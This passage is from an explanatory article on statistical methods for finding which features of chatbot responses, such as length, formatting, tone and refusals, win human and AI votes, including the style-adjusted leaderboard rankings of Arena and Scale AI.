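The −31 is the difference in percentage points between A's win rate when only A refuses and its win rate when only B refuses, not a fall from 50% to 19%. For two responses of equal length, it implies that the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of votes and its opponent 65.5%. The refusing response's share is 15.5 points below the 50% expected if neither refused, and it is 0.64 behind in log-odds. By the same calculation, a response with more Markdown formatting wins 59.5% of votes and is 0.38 ahead in log-odds.

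### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each model predicted votes. The AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen vote that A won than in one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared the 32 features with the full embeddings and with a reward model, which reads the whole text.

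| Votes | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

The features predict almost as well as the reward model on Arena, but do little better than guessing on HH-RLHF. Most of the HH-RLHF shortfall arises before the autoencoder, since the embeddings reach only 0.647. One reason may be that these embeddings leave out the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the HH-RLHF figure to 0.674. A list of coefficients for HH-RLHF would omit most of what the reward model has learned about the votes.

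The features seem reproducible. Movva and colleagues got similar descriptions when they repeated the process on HH-RLHF with a different random start, and again with a different embedding model. The number of features is more arbitrary. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct, describable ones, and one with 128 gave 72. Averaged over all the datasets, the larger autoencoders predicted votes no better. Using 32 features is convenient, but voters may well notice more than 32 things.

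Choosing factors also involves a trade-off between predicting votes and describing the factors behind them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares ways of extracting 32 features, using three language models' votes on 27,734 pairs. With the same kind of autoencoder, 18 features had a passing description, and the AUC for GPT-5.1's votes was 0.61. Extracting the features from inside a neural network trained to predict the votes raised the AUC to 0.81, but at most six of the 32 had a passing description.

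*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the autoencoder inside a reward model. The reward is then an exact weighted sum of the features, so they account for the whole score. But the larger version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active for a single response. GPT-4o describes them from texts that activate them, and some descriptions are broad, such as one that covers scientific calculations, programming and stories with a technical theme. The weights explain the reward model's scores, which may differ from what voters prefer.

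### Principles and justifications

A language model can also suggest factors directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles, a "constitution", from which a language model can reconstruct the votes. The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair and the winner, and proposes principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output".
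2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one from each group at random.
4. A language model reads each pair and marks which response each principle favours, or that the principle is not relevant. The program compares these marks with the actual votes.
5. The program drops principles that do not help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

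To test whether the principles were informative, Findeis and colleagues reversed the votes in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human votes on chatbot responses. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed votes when it picked the better response without principles, but with 66% when it followed principles extracted from other reversed votes. On the original votes, the principles did not help, because GPT-4o already shared most of the voters' preferences. It agreed with 73% of those votes without the principles and 68% with them. High agreement on ordinary votes is therefore weak evidence that a list of principles is correct.

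Steps 4 and 5 are needed because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any vote, but many of these explanations fail on other pairs. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these steps with a random choice of principles, agreement on the reversed votes fell from 66% to 41%.

A principle's accuracy can be converted into a coefficient by taking its log-odds. In Arena votes, people chose the response with a numbered list 62.3% of the time when that principle applied, which gives a coefficient of 0.50. They chose the overly long response 57.1% of the time, which gives 0.29. Neither coefficient is adjusted for the other factor, though responses with numbered lists may also be longer.

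Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest factors from each method on five datasets. With length held equal, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features reliably predicted votes, against 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed Arena voters' preference for Markdown formatting, perhaps partly because the list was so short, since Findeis and colleagues found the numbered-list principle when they tested 400 candidates. The principles tend to be general, such as answering with specifics, while the autoencoder finds narrower patterns. When Movva and colleagues put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles still predicted votes, so each method finds some preferences the other misses.

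Arnaudo and colleagues extract factors from the justifications of a language model used as a judge. The judge describes in free text how two items differ and which has more of each property. A second step groups these remarks into shared features, and a statistical model based on BTL scores every item on each feature. In this model, the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the items differ more on it, so if it doesn't mention tone, that is evidence that the two tones are similar.

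In a test on 200 artificial cover letters containing 16 planted relevant features, the method recovered all 16 at a cost of $3.45. Giving GPT-5.4 all the letters at once and asking for the distinguishing features recovered 13 and cost $0.26. On ChangeMyView, the method's 29 features predicted the successful reply in 62.6% of pairs, only about three points better than word count alone, and the margins of error overlap.

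### The reasons voters give

Some voters in Community Alignment wrote explanations of why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations to find features, so they could check the features against them. For 5,000 votes, GPT-5 judged whether the voter's explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the features were four randomly chosen inactive ones. One voter wrote that the list format of a bike route made it easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of lists instead of prose.

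The match shows that the features often correspond to things voters notice and mention, but it is weaker evidence of why they voted as they did. GPT-5 had instructions to ignore direction, so a voter who praised advice about sustainability would match the sustainability feature even though that feature has a negative coefficient. Active features are also, by design, the ways in which two responses differ, and someone explaining a choice will naturally mention such differences whether or not they decided her vote.

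Movva and colleagues cite psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling more than we can know*, for the point that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. A voter's explanation may be what seems reasonable afterwards, and may also be plainly mistaken. One voter praised a response for making clear that the design program Sketch is for iOS, when the response had named macOS.

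The same caution applies when the voter is a language model. Arnaudo and colleagues use a judge's justifications to show what it rewards, but a fluent justification may not describe what produced the verdict. Researchers can still use stated reasons to come up with factors and to check that a description makes sense to people.

### Factors that do not vary

If two responses are equally polite, their difference in politeness is zero, and the vote between them contributes nothing to the coefficient for politeness. If this is true of every pair, the probability of the votes is the same for any value of the coefficient. The coefficient then cannot be estimated from these votes, even if voters care a great deal about politeness.

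A factor that rarely differs between the two responses has almost the same problem. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 votes, but only ten compare a response with a joke to one without, and the joke wins five of them. The 95% interval for the joke's win rate runs from about 22% to 78%. With 1,000 such pairs and an even split, it would run from about 47% to 53%. The total number of votes is therefore a poor guide to how precisely a dataset measures a particular factor.

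The factors that vary between responses depend on how the responses were written. Voters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, where the responses come from 21 language models, they differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote responses meant to express diverse values, they differ in content, such as sustainability, tradition or saving money. Movva and colleagues call the factors that differ within pairs "measurable preferences" and those that also predict votes "expressed preferences". A developer can find the measurable preferences without any votes, and so can check that the responses differ in the right ways before paying anyone to vote.

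### What a short description leaves out

Two features from the Reddit data have nearly the same description but opposite effects on win rate. The feature for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes has a win-rate change of +29 points, while the feature for detailed responses of several sentences with explanations has a change of −10 points. The features must differ in some way that the descriptions omit.

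A feature's description can also be too broad. Arena's refusal feature, for example, is strongest in pairs where one response refuses a sexual, violent or otherwise toxic request and the other complies. The −31 points are therefore weak evidence about how voters react to other refusals, such as a chatbot declining to give medical advice.

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability has a win-rate change of −34 points, probably because voters were rejecting irrelevant answers. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had little to do with what the user asked for. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged them to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the environment. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the voters described themselves as politically centrist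 or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues recommend interpreting a coefficient by looking at pairs with high, low and middling values of the factor.

### Labels that reveal the winner

In some methods, the labeller knows which response won. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o the preferred and the rejected response and asks which properties probably led to the vote. GPT-4o has to choose one of five options in each of five categories, so every vote is given five reasons, even if the voter clicked at random. For style, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

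Kim and colleagues use these labels to keep a chatbot's training from favouring a few properties too heavily. In a BTL model, such labels would be circular, because they depend partly on the votes the model is meant to explain. Suppose 1,000 voters each judge one pair of responses by tossing a coin. In 600 pairs, one response is visibly clearer, and it wins 300 times. In the other 400, the labeller sees no difference in clarity but knows which response won and labels it clearer. By these labels, the clearer response wins 700 times out of 1,000, so the fitted coefficient is 0.85 when the true one is zero. More votes would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

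Inverse Constitutional AI also shows a language model which response won, but only when the model is proposing principles. The later marking step uses only the texts and the principles, so a principle proposed to explain one vote still has to predict others.

Hiding the winner only partly solves the problem, because a language model can often predict it. GPT-4o's choice of the better response matched 73% of the original AlpacaEval votes. If an analyst asks it to label a vague factor such as "quality", it may mark the response it would choose. A label that only reproduced this choice would have a coefficient of 0.97, larger than the 0.64 for refusals on Arena, but it would not identify anything that voters like. Movva and colleagues guard against this by telling GPT-5 that a description such as "is helpful" is not concrete enough. Analysts who define their own factors can likewise ask whether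 a response gives a source or a worked example instead of whether it is good.

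## Estimating a coefficient for each factor

Once an analyst has measured the factors, she can estimate how much each one adds to a response's chance of winning. This is difficult because responses that differ in one factor usually differ in others too. An invented set of 100 votes shows how well different methods handle this problem. In every pair, one response is accurate and the other is not, and one is long and the other short.

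| Pair | Votes | Wins for the accurate response |
|---|---|---|
| The accurate response is the longer one | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| The accurate response is the shorter one | 20 | 16 (80%) |

The accurate response wins at the same rate in both kinds of pair, so length makes no difference to these votes. The longer response still wins 68 of them because it is usually the accurate one. A good method should attribute these wins to accuracy and give length a coefficient of zero.

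### Factors as players

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) fits the BTL model to the factors themselves, treating each factor as a player in a tournament. When one response beats another, each factor found only in the winner counts as beating each factor found only in the loser. Suppose a fluent, accurate, long summary beats a fluent, inaccurate, short one. Fluency cancels out because both summaries have it, and the vote becomes four games: accurate beats inaccurate, accurate beats short, long beats inaccurate, and long beats short. An update like Zermelo's estimates each factor's strength from all the games, and the strengths are then scaled to add up to 1.

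Hu and colleagues applied the method to 5,000 human votes on summaries of Reddit posts, drawn at random from about 83,800 that OpenAI had published. They described each summary using 37 factors. Most of these come from sorting the summaries into four bands on each of eight measures, such as length in characters, the number of invented facts, and how much of the post's text the summary reuses. Others are yes-or-no properties, such as whether the summary is fluent or serves the same purpose as the post (asking for advice, for example).

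GPT-4 labelled the factors that require reading the text. It split each summary into single facts, then checked whether each fact matched the post and concerned its main subject. In a manual check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 had split 43 (86%) correctly. It was 89% accurate at detecting invented facts and 83% at judging whether a fact concerned the main subject.

| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | .0742 |
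| Unambiguous | .0591 |
| Same style as the post | .0499 |
| Fluent | .0428 |
| No invented facts | .0377 |
| Longest quarter of summaries, in characters | .0335 |
| Shortest quarter of summaries, in characters | .0139 |
| Many facts off the main subject | .0100 |
| Many invented facts | .0067 |

With 37 factors, the average strength is .027. It makes more sense to compare factors on the same scale than factors on different scales. "No invented facts" is 5.6 times as strong as "many invented facts", and the longest quarter is 2.4 times as strong as the shortest. By the BTL formula, "same purpose as the post" would beat "many invented facts" in 92% of games, but this does not predict any vote because no voter chooses between those two factors.

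Even these comparisons can mislead, as the 100 invented votes show. They produce 400 games. "Long" beats "short" 68 to 32 and "inaccurate" 64 to 16, mostly in pairs where the long response was also the accurate one. The fitted strengths are:

| Accurate | Long | Short | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| .49 | .29 | .14 | .08 |

"Long" looks twice as strong as "short", although length made no difference. The method also exaggerates the effect of accuracy. It rates "accurate" 5.9 times as strong as "inaccurate", but accurate responses won at odds of only 4 to 1. Both errors occur because the method gives every factor of a winning response full credit for the win, including factors that had nothing to do with it.

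Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is "quite strong", but argue that the BTL model generally works well even when the assumption fails. As a check, they added meaningless random factors and found that none came out among the most or least favoured. This is reassuring about factors unrelated to winning, but it does not help with length in the invented votes, which is related to winning through accuracy.

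The real factors overlap in the same way. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries tend to cover little of the post, and that well-written summaries tend to have fewer invented facts. "Same purpose as the post" may therefore rank first partly because summaries with that purpose are also better in other ways. The table shows which factors winning summaries tend to have, but not how much each factor contributes to winning.

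Hu and colleagues also conclude that longer Reddit summaries are not always better, because the longest quarter ranks only eighth among the 37 factors. But the longest quarter has a slightly higher strength (.0335) than the second-longest (.0320), and the two shorter quarters are weaker. This suggests that the benefit of extra length levels off rather than reverses.

Turning one vote into many games also exaggerates how much evidence there is. If two summaries fall into different bands on all eight measures, their one vote produces at least 64 games. Treating these games as independent would make the margins of error far too small. The method also ignores how confident the voters were. They marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and in 30% of the 5,000 votes they marked one summary as "definitely" better, while in 26% they marked it as only "possibly" better. GPT-4 picked the same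 summary as the voter in 81% of the definite cases and 61% of the possible ones, which suggests that the less confident votes contain less information.

### Regression on factor differences

A logistic regression can avoid the problem of shared credit by estimating all the coefficients together:

log-odds that A beats B = coefficient₁ × difference₁ + coefficient₂ × difference₂ + …

For the 100 votes, let A be the accurate response. The accuracy difference is then always +1. The length difference is +1 if A is the longer response and −1 if it is the shorter. Each kind of pair gives an equation:

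- A longer: accuracy coefficient + length coefficient = ln(64/16) = 1.39
- A shorter: accuracy coefficient − length coefficient = ln(16/4) = 1.39

The only solution is a coefficient of 1.39 for accuracy and 0 for length. We can separate the two effects because the accurate response is the shorter one in 20 of the pairs.

The regression gives length the right coefficient only because it also includes accuracy. With length alone, the coefficient would be ln(68/32), or 0.75. To compare the tournament method's result with a coefficient, we can take the logarithm of the ratio of a factor's strength to its opposite's. For length, this is also close to 0.75, even though the tournament method includes accuracy.

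| Method | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Factors as players | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Regression on length alone | not included | 0.75 |
| Regression on accuracy and length | 1.39 | 0 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used regression on factor differences to compare the preferences of people and 32 language models. They took 5,240 early single-turn Arena votes, excluding ties, and had the language models vote on the same pairs. GPT-4-Turbo rated each response from 0 to 3 on most of the 29 properties, and a program counted words. Each rating difference became +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of the property, so friendliness ratings of 3 against 0 count the same as 2 against 1.

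Li and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each kind of request, such as creative writing, coding or advice. They report each coefficient as the chance that a response wins when it is ahead on that property alone. These are their results for errors, averaged over the kinds of request:

| Response has fewer | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as voter |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
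| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

They conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. The difference for severe errors is large, but GPT-4-Turbo also decided what counted as an error. If it mistakenly marks a correct statement as wrong, it will probably vote against that response too, while a human voter who knows better will look insensitive to errors. Four members of the team checked the labels and agreed with 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had detected, so mislabeling could explain some of the difference. A low coefficient may also mean that voters did not notice the errors, rather than that they did not mind them.

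The method also makes all the coefficients smaller. Li and colleagues use a Bayesian regression, which combines the votes with a prior assumption that coefficients are probably close to zero. It takes a lot of votes to outweigh this assumption. With the 100 invented votes, the assumption would lower the most probable coefficient for accuracy from 1.39 to 0.85, which means a win rate of 70% instead of 80%. With 400 votes in the same proportions, the coefficient would be 1.24. Most of the groups that Li and colleagues analyzed had about 400 votes, so their percentages are probably somewhat too close to 50%. This affects people and GPT-4-Turbo alike, so it does not explain the difference between them.

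People also tended to vote against responses that admitted a limitation, especially when the request was unsafe. They tended to prefer responses that supported their own opinions. In casual conversation and questions about values, length had the highest coefficient of all 29 properties for human voters. But the regression does not account for which language model wrote each response, so some of the effect of length could come from better models writing longer responses.

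### Adding a score for each language model

To deal with this, the analyst can estimate the factor coefficients together with a score for each language model:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A's language model − score of B's language model) + coefficient₁ × difference₁ + …

Suppose that one language model wrote all the accurate responses in the 100 votes, another wrote all the inaccurate ones, and nobody measured accuracy. A regression on length alone would again give length a coefficient of 0.75. If the regression also includes a score for each language model, the accurate model's score is 1.39 higher and the length coefficient is 0, because the difference in scores accounts for the effect of accuracy.

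This works because each language model in the example is either always accurate or never accurate. A score measures a language model's average strength, not how its responses vary in quality. If a language model writes longer responses on the prompts it answers best, the coefficient for length will still partly reflect the quality of those responses.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, uses this design to adjust Arena's ranking for style. LMSYS is the research group that ran Arena before Arena became a company. Some users were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked above Claude models they thought were better. LMSYS suspected that long, attractively formatted responses were winning votes, so it added four factors to the regression: the numbers of tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text.

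It measures each difference relative to the total for the two responses:

factor difference = normalised value of (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

For responses of 520 and 500 tokens, the fraction is 20/1,020, or 0.02. For responses of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33. An extra 20 tokens counts for more when both responses are short, and a response twice as long as its opponent always gets 0.33. The fraction is less suitable for headers, because if one response has no headers, the fraction is 1 whether the other has one header or twenty.

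LMSYS does not define the "normalize" step in its post. The usual method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which makes one unit a fairly typical difference between two responses. Length and number of headers have very different ranges, so the division also makes their coefficients comparable.

LMSYS also fitted the regression with length alone and with formatting alone:

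| Factors in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two language models have equal scores, a response that is one unit ahead in length and equal in formatting has a 56% chance of winning. A one-unit lead in lists alone gives a 50.8% chance. A response one unit ahead on all four factors would have a 58% chance, and about three-quarters of that advantage would come from length.

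Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Responses with more lists tend to be longer, so when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. Adding formatting reduces the coefficient for length only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor.

Of the two coefficients for lists, 0.111 gives the better prediction when we know only the formatting of two responses, but we should use 0.031 when we also know that they are equally long. Neither is necessarily the effect of telling a chatbot to use more lists. That instruction might also make its responses longer, and 0.031 would leave out any votes gained from the extra length.

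Also controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found a much larger coefficient of 0.38 for Markdown formatting on Arena votes. Their regression doesn't include scores for the language models, so part of the difference may arise because better models use more formatting. They also excluded maths and coding prompts and measured formatting differently, which may explain some of the difference too.

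The adjustment changed the positions of several well-known language models. Language models can share a rank when the votes do not clearly separate them.

| Language model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

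On difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it ranked sixth on the overall leaderboard both before and after the full adjustment.

Claude 3 Opus gains more ranks from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, although length has the larger coefficient. The change in a language model's score depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. If its responses are usually one unit longer than theirs, adjusting for length lowers its score by about 0.249, or 43 Elo points. If its responses are average in length, the adjustment hardly changes its score, even if the coefficient is large.

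### What a style-adjusted score means

A style-adjusted score describes how well a language model does against others when their responses are equal on the style factors in the regression. Suppose model X beats Y in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its responses are usually one unit longer. If length has a coefficient of 0.249, X's adjusted lead is about 0.16, which gives it a predicted win rate of 54% when the responses are equally long.

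X's developer can't use the adjusted score of 54% to predict how X would do if it wrote shorter responses, because the score comes from pairs in which the responses happened to be closer in length, and nobody had told X to be brief in those pairs. Shorter responses might leave out useful content and win fewer than 54% of votes, or they might leave out only repetition and appeal to voters more.

LMSYS hopes the adjusted scores will better reflect a language model's "intrinsic ability", and describes the adjustment as a step towards separating style from substance. This is a bit optimistic for length, since a longer response often says more. If voters choose a recipe because it includes cooking times, those times are substance, but they also add tokens, so the adjustment attributes some of their effect to length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both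 longer and better, and says that its analysis is still observational.

Someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is may want the ordinary score, because it reflects everything voters saw, including length. The adjusted score is more useful to someone who thinks length and formatting win undeserved votes, though it still reflects every aspect of style that the regression leaves out, such as humour or flattery.

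### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the response to style control. They had noticed that newer language models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive and wanted to know whether this helped the models' rankings. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's tone into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. They gave it the user's messages as well as the responses, but told it to judge only the chatbot's tone.

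| Factor | All factors | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length is again by far the largest factor. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduces the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third, so cheerful responses seem to have won partly because they were also longer or more heavily formatted. Emojis make almost no difference once tone is included, with a coefficient of −0.0039. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, but if one unit is one standard deviation, it would take about a million votes to distinguish a coefficient this small from zero,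 and more if emojis and tone tend to go together.

The unadjusted win rates for tone look much more impressive than its coefficient. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these rates also reflect everything else that differs between such responses, such as their length and the language models that wrote them. The coefficient is also in different units, standard deviations of the difference between two responses. If only 5% of responses were very positive, one standard deviation would be about 0.31, and going from "not very positive" to "very positive" would be a change of 3.2 units. The coefficient of 0.0285 would then amount to 0.09 in log-odds, which is larger but still only a 52% chance of winning.

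Chen and colleagues conclude that voters tend to prefer emotional responses, whether positive or negative, to neutral, factual ones. Their figures support this for positive tones but not for negative ones, because neutral responses beat negative ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses did beat neutral ones, but only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think they may have won because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". A coefficient for very negative tone averages these prompts with others where an insult would be unwelcome.

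After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues say that the first two were known for stylistic and emotional appeal and that Claude's style was more subdued, so the changes are in the expected direction.

### Waiting time on Scale AI's leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and waiting time. Its votes come from people who are already using a chat application. From time to time, the application shows a user two responses, one from the language model she has been talking to and one from another, with both names hidden. The regression is:

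log-odds that the left response wins = difference in scores + constant + effect of continuing the conversation + length, Markdown and loading-time terms

The constant allows for a general advantage of appearing on the left, and the next term for an advantage or disadvantage of being the language model the user was already talking to. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, whereas Arena divides that difference by the total.

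The left response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If neither side of the screen has an advantage, the longer response wins 67% of such contests, the shorter one wins 20%, and the other 13% are ties. Without the ties, the longer response wins 77%, which is 1.21 in log-odds. These win rates are unadjusted, and the report does not give the regression coefficients, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 1.21 remains after accounting for which language models wrote the responses.

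The report does show how the ranking changes with each adjustment:

| Language model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models write the longest responses and fall in the ranking when the regression adjusts for length. OpenAI's o3 often responds without Markdown, and it rises from ninth to fifth when the regression adjusts for formatting alone. It is ninth again when the regression makes all the adjustments together.

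Responses that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign that the language model is thinking hard, but adds that something unmeasured may be responsible. One possibility is extra reasoning, which takes time and can improve a response, so longer waits may be associated with winning even if users would rather not wait. Adjusting for loading time would then remove some of the benefit of reasoning from a language model's score. This matters for Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which falls from second to seventh when the regression adjusts for loading time alone.

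### What Arena controls for now

Arena still uses regression with a score for each language model. LMArena's open-source program *Arena-Rank* calculates the leaderboards, with the extra terms for the style-controlled ones. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has recorded every change of method in a public log since July 2025.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows no change to the length and formatting factors between August 2025 and October 2026. It does not mention tone or emojis, although Chen and colleagues had said sentiment control would soon come to all categories of the leaderboard. The published record therefore supports the claim that Arena adjusts its text ranking for length and formatting, but not that it adjusts for tone.

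In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search responses differently from votes on general chat, so a coefficient estimated from general chat would have corrected search scores by the wrong amount. Arena made the ordinary BTL ranking the default on its search leaderboard while it studied these effects.

In May 2026 Arena added two factors unrelated to the text of the responses. It had started turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen language models. In these votes, the response on the left had an advantage, and so did a language model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. If a user had been chatting with an OpenAI model, for example, another OpenAI model had an advantage over one from Google. Arena now estimates a coefficient for each advantage in the text, vision, search and document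 rankings, so that the language models' scores no longer include it.

These two coefficients are easier to interpret than the one for length. Few people would say that a response deserves to win because it is on the left, so an analyst can remove that advantage without risking the loss of something valuable. The advantage of coming from the same company is slightly less clear, because it may reflect only familiarity, or a language model from the same company may also continue the conversation more smoothly.

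### Converting coefficients into win rates

A response's log-odds of winning equal the coefficient times the factor difference, plus the log-odds the response would have without that difference. The logistic function converts this sum into a win rate. The table shows win rates for a difference of one unit. The coefficients for errors come from the average percentages that Li and colleagues report.

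| Factor | Coefficient | Chance rises from 50% to | From 75% to | From 90% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists (Arena, 2024) | 0.031 | 50.8% | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| Length (Arena, 2024) | 0.249 | 56.2% | 79.4% | 92.0% |
| Fewer severe errors, human voters | 0.53 | 62.9% | 83.5% | 93.8% |
| Fewer severe errors, GPT-4-Turbo as voter | 1.16 | 76.2% | 90.6% | 96.6% |

The 56% for length therefore applies only when the two responses are otherwise equally likely to win. In many real comparisons, one response is already favored, so one unit of length adds less than 6 percentage points on average.

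Movva and colleagues report the difference in win rate between having more of a factor and having less of it. On that measure, one unit of length makes a difference of 12.4 points (56.2% against 43.8%), so their 19 points for Markdown should be compared with 12.4 points for length, not with the 6 points by which 56.2% exceeds 50%.

The coefficients for severe errors and length are in different units, so the table does not show that human voters care twice as much about severe errors as about length. For errors, one unit means that one response has fewer of them, whether by one or by five. For length, it is one unit on Arena's normalised scale. When one response is twice as long as the other, the difference is 0.33 before normalisation. If Arena's unit is a standard deviation, we would need to know its size to work out the effect of that difference. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference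 would be 1.1 units and would give the longer response a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be 1.7 units and the chance would be 60%.

Strengths from the tournament method do not convert into win rates this way, even after taking logarithms. In the 100 invented votes, adding the log-strength gaps for accuracy and length gives an accurate, long response a log-odds advantage of 2.46 over an inaccurate, short one. This predicts a win rate of 92%, but the accurate response won 80% of those votes.

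## What the votes leave undetermined

More votes narrow the margin of error around a coefficient, but some quantities would stay unknown even with unlimited votes. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it to a single value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to choices between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Even an infinite, exhaustive set of choices is not enough to recover the rewards behind them whenever two different sets of reward values give every possible choice the same probability.

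### The zero point

The BTL formula uses only differences between scores, so the analyst has to choose a zero. For language models X, Y and Z, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0 predict the same votes as scores of 100.9, 100.4 and 100. In their survey, Fang and colleagues say the usual choice is either to make the scores add up to zero or to set one competitor's score to zero. Arena does something similar to the second with its reference model.

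A score therefore has no meaning on its own. If every language model improved by the same amount, the votes between them would stay the same, and so would the leaderboard. The margin of error around a single score also depends on where zero is set, because a reference model fixed at zero has no margin of error. The gap between two scores and the margin of error around that gap are the same wherever zero is set.

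Voters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their votes do not determine the zero point of each prompt's rewards. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to a tax question rewards of 4.1 and 3.1, and gives two poems written for another prompt 1.5 and 0.5. In both cases, it predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of votes. Subtracting 3 from both tax rewards would leave these predictions unchanged, so the votes do not imply that the tax responses are better than the poems. A developer who discarded every response with a reward below 2 would lose both poems without any basis in the votes.

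For the same reason, the analyst cannot estimate a coefficient for the prompt's topic or length, which both responses share. She can still estimate whether the topic changes another factor's effect, for example whether extra words win more votes on coding prompts than on requests for advice.

### Habits that never vary

Now suppose X ends every response with a question to the user, while Y and Z never do. To find out how much of X's score of 0.9 is due to the closing question, the analyst adds a factor for it. Each total score is then the language model's own score plus the coefficient times the factor.

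| Coefficient for the closing question | Own scores of X, Y and Z | X beats Y | X beats Z | Y beats Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 62% | 71% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 62% | 71% | 60% |
| −1 | 1.9, 0.4, 0 | 62% | 71% | 60% |

If the coefficient is 0, the question makes no difference and X wins because it is better than Y in other ways. If it is 0.5, X and Y are otherwise equally good and the question accounts for all of X's lead. If it is −1, voters dislike the question and X wins despite it. All three explanations predict the same votes, so no number of votes can show which is correct.

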